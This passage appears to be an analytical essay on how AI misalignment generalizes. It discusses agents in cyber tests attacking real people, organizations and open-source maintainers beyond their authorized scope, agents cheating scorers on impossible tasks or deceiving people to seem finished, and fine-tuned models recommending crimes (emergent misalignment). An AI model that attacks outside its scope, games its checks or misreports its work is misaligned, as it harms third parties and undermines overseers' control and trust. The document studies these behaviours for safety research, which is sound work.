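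The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had a smaller incident that month. It reviewed 122 runs of its cyber tests and found that agents had acted outside the test's scope 19 times, across 10 of the runs. Seventeen cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, directed at real people and organizations. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm. According to IT Brief UK, AISI attributed the behaviour to the agent's persistence in pursuing its assigned objective.

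In a passage that Willison quotes from its technical paper, AISI was less sure how far the agent recognized that its targets were real people. If the agent thought they were part of a simulation, it was mistaken about its surroundings, and a clear explanation might have stopped it. Its behavior would then be weaker evidence of bad values than the Hugging Face attack.

### Failures that are competent but not consistent

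An agent may leave its scope in one run and stay within it in the next. The security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time in OpenAI's own evaluation.

This figure exposes a limit of error-incoherence. Treat the runs as repeated attempts at one task, and score a run 1 if the model went beyond its target and 0 if it didn't. The right score is always 0. Sol's average is 0.48, which gives

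- Bias² = 0.48² ≈ 0.23
- Variance = 0.48 × 0.52 ≈ 0.25
- Error = 0.23 + 0.25 = 0.48

Its error-incoherence is therefore about 52%. For a model that went beyond its target in only 10% of runs, the same calculation gives 90%, so its failures would count as mostly random. Each of those failures could still be a long and skilful piece of work, because error-incoherence measures only how predictably a model fails. A developer who saw only the percentage might expect industrial accidents and overlook the possibility of a successful attack.

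Comparisons between models can also mislead. Completing an attack takes both willingness and ability, so a new model that completes more attacks than an older one might be more capable without being more willing. Counting attempts and successes separately would help distinguish the two.

Whether a model stays within its authorized scope also seems to depend a lot on the situation. Astra never went beyond its authorized target in OpenAI's evaluation, but Socket points out that it attempted simulated attacks on open-source software maintainers in independent evaluations. One would expect this variation if context determines which of its learned behaviours a model shows.

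These incidents are also a biased sample, because an agent that acts outside its scope and fails is much less likely to make the news than one that breaks into a company. Even in AISI's July review, 112 of the 122 runs contained no out-of-scope actions. The incidents show that competent misbehaviour happens, but not what proportion of failures take that form.

### What training may have rewarded

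The agents might have behaved badly because their goals failed to generalize. They might also have been doing what their training had rewarded all along. Hägele and colleagues draw a similar distinction by dividing bias into two parts:

BIAS = BIAS(mesa) + BIAS(spec)

BIAS(mesa) is the average gap between what a model does and what its training objective rewards. BIAS(spec) is the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. The researchers didn't think their tasks contained much BIAS(spec), but they warned that it could come to dominate in more capable models, so they recommend more work on badly specified rewards.

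The attack on Hugging Face would look the same to an observer whether it came from a flawed reward or from goal misgeneralization. If training had rewarded agents for passing tests by any route, an agent that breaks the rules to pass a test is doing what it was rewarded for. Its goal has carried over from training along with its skills, and the fault is in the reward, as with the coding agent that loosened the energy grid's safety limits. If training had instead always penalized agents for leaving their scope, and they left it only in an unfamiliar setting, that would be goal misgeneralization.

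The details somewhat suggest that the agents were pursuing the reward. They concentrated on the scorer and kept going when legitimate methods failed. The investigators estimated that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets were impossible to beat in the intended way, so many agents could succeed only by cheating. METR (2026) had already found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish, or to seem to have finished. It knew of no agents outside artificial scenarios that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. One would expect training on scored tasks to make agents seek good scores, which is a much narrower aim than those in most stories about the sharp left turn.

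Even so, the agents knew the limits on their task and went past them anyway, as defenders of the general-learner view would expect. Those defenders could also say they predicted this imbalance, in which a reward teaches general skill but not respect for rules. That would support their claim about what training produces, but it wouldn't show that a goal that was right in training went wrong under distribution shift, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how unfamiliar the situation was to these agents.

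The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to investigate the motives behind the worst incidents and how training and deployment produced them. Training records are the obvious place to start, since they should show how often agents earned rewards for solutions outside their scope. Developers could also put fresh copies of a model in the same situation but give them tasks they can solve honestly. If the copies stay within their scope, the original, impossible tasks probably triggered the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues couldn't try this with the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access even for its own researchers.

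## How far trained values carry beyond their training situations

If an AI system's values are local heuristics, as shard theory suggests, training them in one domain should change little elsewhere. For example, a model that learns to admit uncertainty about medicine should be just as likely as before to cheat on a programming test. Beren Millidge expects values to generalize much further. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), he argues that judging outcomes is easier than achieving them, so a system's judgement should remain reliable in situations where its skills fail.

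### Whether good judgement is enough

Millidge started from other researchers' offhand conjecture about training language models with human feedback. They suggested that the reward model, which scores answers, usually generalizes better than the policy, which writes them. A reward model also takes little extra compute, since a small network or even a single layer on top of the main model is often enough.

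His other reasons are more general. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A judge who is unsure about an outcome can assume it is bad, but an agent that is unsure how to act has to explore in the right way. Small children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. Adults' troubles mostly come from not knowing what they want or being unable to get it, and seldom from mistaking a bad outcome for a good one.

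Some of these reasons are weaker than they look. A reward model can be small because it relies on the large model beneath it to interpret the text, so it will probably misjudge text that the large model misinterprets. Assuming the worst about unfamiliar outcomes helps only if the system can detect that they are unfamiliar. Millidge himself warns that a policy trained hard against a much simpler reward model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. He also admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that acts partly on learned habit.

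The best reply is that a system can judge outcomes well without acting on its judgement. According to *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, training favours simple solutions, which helps competence carry over to new situations more than it helps good behaviour do so. If this is right, judging outcomes is just another capability, and the fact that it generalises widely is little evidence of what a system will pursue.

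One commenter on *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* thought that how far values carry depends on what they are attached to. Many human drives respond to simple sensory signals such as sweetness, which ice cream supplies as well as fruit does. A system whose values are attached to a concept such as honesty should apply them wherever it can apply the concept. If Byrnes is right that the larger dispute depends on autonomous learning, experiments on today's models can't settle it, but they can still show whether training values in a narrow setting affects behavior only in that setting.

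### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow lesson

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that most of the effect disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course, so the code alone can't have caused it.

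The model gave misaligned answers only some of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for interesting behaviour, and a fairer estimate of 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

Training a model on bad advice can make it misaligned on unrelated subjects, just as training it on bad code can. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on wrong answers about subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not cause this misalignment.

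Reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment, although the model received only a single number for each answer. Wang and colleagues suspected that training had strengthened something already in the model, because so little information was unlikely to be enough to create a new character.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. By comparing these features before and after fine-tuning, they narrowed 2.1 million of them down to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. They named the most powerful one the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Some reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

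Nadaf tested the persona explanation on a 14-billion-parameter model. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response didn't change, any difference in internal activity reflected how the model represented the speaker. These differences had a lot in common across four unrelated domains.

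Nadaf then removed this persona-related activity throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equally large random part of the activity changed nothing. Adding the persona activity to a model without the harmful training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This is good evidence that many kinds of misbehaviour can depend on a few shared parts of a network. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, which may be part of why it prevented the broad misalignment. Nadaf's model also didn't reproduce the original contrast between insecure and educational code. It gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

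A defender of the heuristic view could explain this spread by saying that many local rules share one component, much as the same arithmetic neurons serve several formats. But that makes it harder to argue that capabilities and alignment degrade together, because a change to the shared component could alter a model's conduct almost everywhere without affecting its skills.

### How reliable the effect is

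Later studies have made emergent misalignment look less universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code and copies of the same models on secure code for comparison. They asked the models to finish sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

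Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one of their two runs. Misalignment appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs that produced it, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code. The models seem to learn the narrow task first and become more broadly misaligned only with further training.

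Details of the training data, such as response length, matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models at first seemed to recover after training on only a few good examples, but most of this recovery came from a difference in response length. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Wang and colleagues had found that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Length may have played a part there too, which would be worth checking.

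Misalignment from fine-tuning also spreads unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Some questions were apparently more susceptible to misaligned answers even before fine-tuning.

### Misalignment and competence side by side

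A model that gives a harmful answer may have become misaligned, or it may have become worse at answering questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions from the same domain as the training data.

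If r is the rate of some misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards, they measured the change as

Shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5, because the rate has gone half of the way to 100%. They also measured capability, using science questions, mathematics problems and tests of following instructions, and coherence, the share of answers that made sense. These are the averages over all the datasets:

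| Model | Misalignment shift | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

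The models' values often changed while their scores on capability tests held up. Three of the four Qwen and Gemma models whose values shifted by about 0.2 scored slightly better than before. But coherence, another measure of competence, fell in every model whose values changed much. Qwen3-8B still did well on the tests, but about a quarter more of its open-ended answers made little sense. Ministral got worse on all three measures, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost capability.

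The table therefore provides a little evidence for joint degradation and some evidence against it. Coherence didn't track misalignment closely: Qwen3-8B lost the most coherence but had only a moderate shift in misalignment. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run. Qwen3.8-27B may have avoided these effects because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

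Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between misalignment and model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a fairly strong one. The results may be compatible because Schreiber and Goldstein mainly used insecure code. When Domingues and colleagues trained their smaller models on insecure code, the models gave no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions. Other datasets had much larger effects.

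Models with the same misalignment rate on those eight questions often misbehaved in different ways. In 68% of pairs with the same rate, the two models' shifts on at least one behaviour, most often deception, differed by more than 0.20. Training that only turned a single toxic persona up or down would not produce such varied patterns.

### Training good traits in one domain

Good values can also spread beyond the situations they were trained in. In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried to produce the reverse of emergent misalignment. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they wrote training conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, across 12 domains. In one conversation, a user writing about turmeric and Crohn's disease asks whether a study the assistant cited earlier is real. The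 assistant should withdraw the claim and describe only evidence the user can check.

These conversations made up 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest was standard. A baseline model trained on standard data alone for the same amount of computing time. The researchers compared the two on 53 evaluations that others had built independently or that OpenAI already used. The model with the added conversations did better on 44, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

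The training data covered 12 domains, so some of these gains could reflect overlap with the tests. The researchers therefore trained another model whose special 5% covered only health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations, with 14 significant gains and one significant loss. On programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A model trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health evaluations.

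Rules that apply only in health conversations cannot easily explain these results. A third model, trained on the multi-domain conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness, showed no significant gains, so the gains depended on the reward. The model with the full set of traits matched or beat the baseline on every capability test and scored 7.1 points higher on a software engineering test.

Some of the improvement came from the model refusing more often. It refused, at least partly, in 23.9% of cases on the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday conversations, up from 1.5%. But the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers looked only at questions that both models had answered.

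It is less clear which value the model learned. Graders rewarded answers that looked honest and careful, and such answers also score well on many of the evaluations, so a model that had learned to please graders could do well in both training and evaluation. The impossible programming tasks are better evidence because the model can pass their tests only by cheating, but a score of 0.400 means it still cheated often. Jagadeesh and colleagues also considered whether the model behaved well because it recognized tests. It beat the baseline on 14 of 16 evaluations based on real use, though the average gain was only 3.6 points. This makes recognizing artificial tests a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

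The good traits also seemed to limit emergent misalignment. After the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, the trained model's score on a health test fell by 0.31, and a comparison model's fell by 0.35. On a test of general misalignment, the trained model's score fell by 0.08 and the comparison model's by 0.36. So the trained model learned most of the harmful behavior on health but showed much less of it elsewhere.

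However, the comparison model was not trained with reinforcement learning. Any long period of such training might have made behaviour harder to change, even without the special conversations.

### Why good behaviour is still patchy

Jagadeesh and colleagues found that, across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, doing well on one alignment evaluation only very weakly predicted doing well on another, which suggests that good behaviour is not a single trait. The average rank correlation between pairs of evaluations was 0.107, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Shuffled data gave values between −0.019 and 0.029, so the weak relationship is probably real.

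The researchers also looked for the single combination of scores that captured the most variation between models. It explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. They read both results as signs that alignment evaluations share some structure. One could equally stress that this combination leaves about 72% of the variance unexplained.

Training can have broad effects even if models' scores on different evaluations are only weakly correlated. Regular exercise improves most people's running and swimming, yet the best runners in a group of athletes may be mediocre swimmers. OpenAI's models differ in size, data and training methods, and any of these could affect one evaluation more than another. Noise in the evaluations would also lower the correlations. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a model that does well on tests of honesty will also do well on tests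 of sabotage.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Language models learn from many stories about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and some researchers worry that models may come to behave like the systems in those stories. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that training on synthetic documents about misaligned AI made models choose worse actions, while training on documents about aligned AI made them choose better ones.

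OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether such effects survive the later stages of training. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and post-training, when developers shape how it answers. The researchers took a model similar in size to o4-mini and made three versions:

- One trained on 230,000 documents in which an AI chooses an aligned action.
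- One trained on 230,000 documents in which an AI chooses a misaligned action.
- One had no extra documents.

All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, which included reinforcement learning but no safety training.

The documents still affected answers to multiple-choice questions about the same sort of fictional scenarios. The version with aligned documents chose the best actions, and the version with misaligned documents chose the worst. The difference was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly further from the documents.

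In chat tests, the two versions with extra documents scored about the same on all but two evaluations. The version with aligned documents behaved better in a scenario that tempted it to blackmail someone, but the version with misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the version without extra documents. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three versions' average scores didn't differ significantly.

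All three also performed about equally on difficult science questions and competitive programming. At first sight, this matches the general-learner view's prediction that the effect of training on values fades as situations become less familiar, while competence holds.

The difference between the versions disappeared in the experiment, but this doesn't show that alignment fell, because two models can also become more alike when both behave well. Scores on most of the chat tests rose during reinforcement learning, whichever documents the model had been trained on. The general capability tests are also weak evidence of how far competence generalizes, because all three versions had the same training in reasoning. These tests show that the documents did no damage, but not that skills and values were both present at first and only the skills lasted.

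The simplest explanation is that later training overrode a weak intervention. The documents contained about 340 million tokens, which OpenAI acknowledges may not have been enough, and they described fictional AI systems in a narrow range of situations. Training on them also involved no rewards. Reading about an honest assistant gives a model practice at predicting text, but being rewarded for honest answers gives it practice at being honest. Jagadeesh and colleagues, by contrast, included their conversations in reinforcement learning.

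This would fit a hypothesis that a model's values depend mostly on the part of training that gave it its skills. That hypothesis would also explain why misaligned documents did so little harm. OpenAI suggests another possibility, that training on either aligned or misaligned documents made alignment more salient to the model, so it later learned good behaviour faster. These experiments did not directly test either explanation.

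### Broad values and correct values

The experiments are evidence against the view that trained values apply only in situations like those used in training. Training a model on bad car advice can lead it to suggest robbing banks, and rewarding careful medical answers can reduce cheating in code. The effects of midtraining didn't spread in this way, but that doesn't overturn these results, because midtraining is a different kind of training at an earlier stage. How far a value spreads seems to depend on how developers train it, for how long, and in which model.

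A value can generalize broadly without being correct. Training that produced emergent misalignment and training on beneficial traits both changed behaviour far from the training data, the first for the worse and the second for the better. Broader generalization increases both the benefit of a correct value and the harm of a wrong one. A slightly mistaken reward in one domain could therefore affect conduct in many others, though developers could notice the mistake sooner because it would show up in more tests.

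The results for beneficial traits also count against a strong version of the general-learner view, which holds that varied training produces general skills but only narrow good behaviour. Defenders of this view can reply that the tests measured how a model behaves while people can still correct it, and that experience of the world corrects false beliefs but not bad values. This may be true of much more autonomous systems, but it doesn't explain why health training made a current model cheat less at programming.

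None of these studies tested one trained model in situations progressively further from its training while measuring both competence and alignment in the same runs. Domingues and colleagues came closest by measuring both in the same models, but they changed the models by fine-tuning them. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested values in unfamiliar domains but measured capability on separate, standard benchmarks. OpenAI's midtraining tests moved further from the documents, but the tasks also changed in difficulty and format. A model could therefore keep its values in every domain these studies tested but lose them under a shift that leaves its skills intact.
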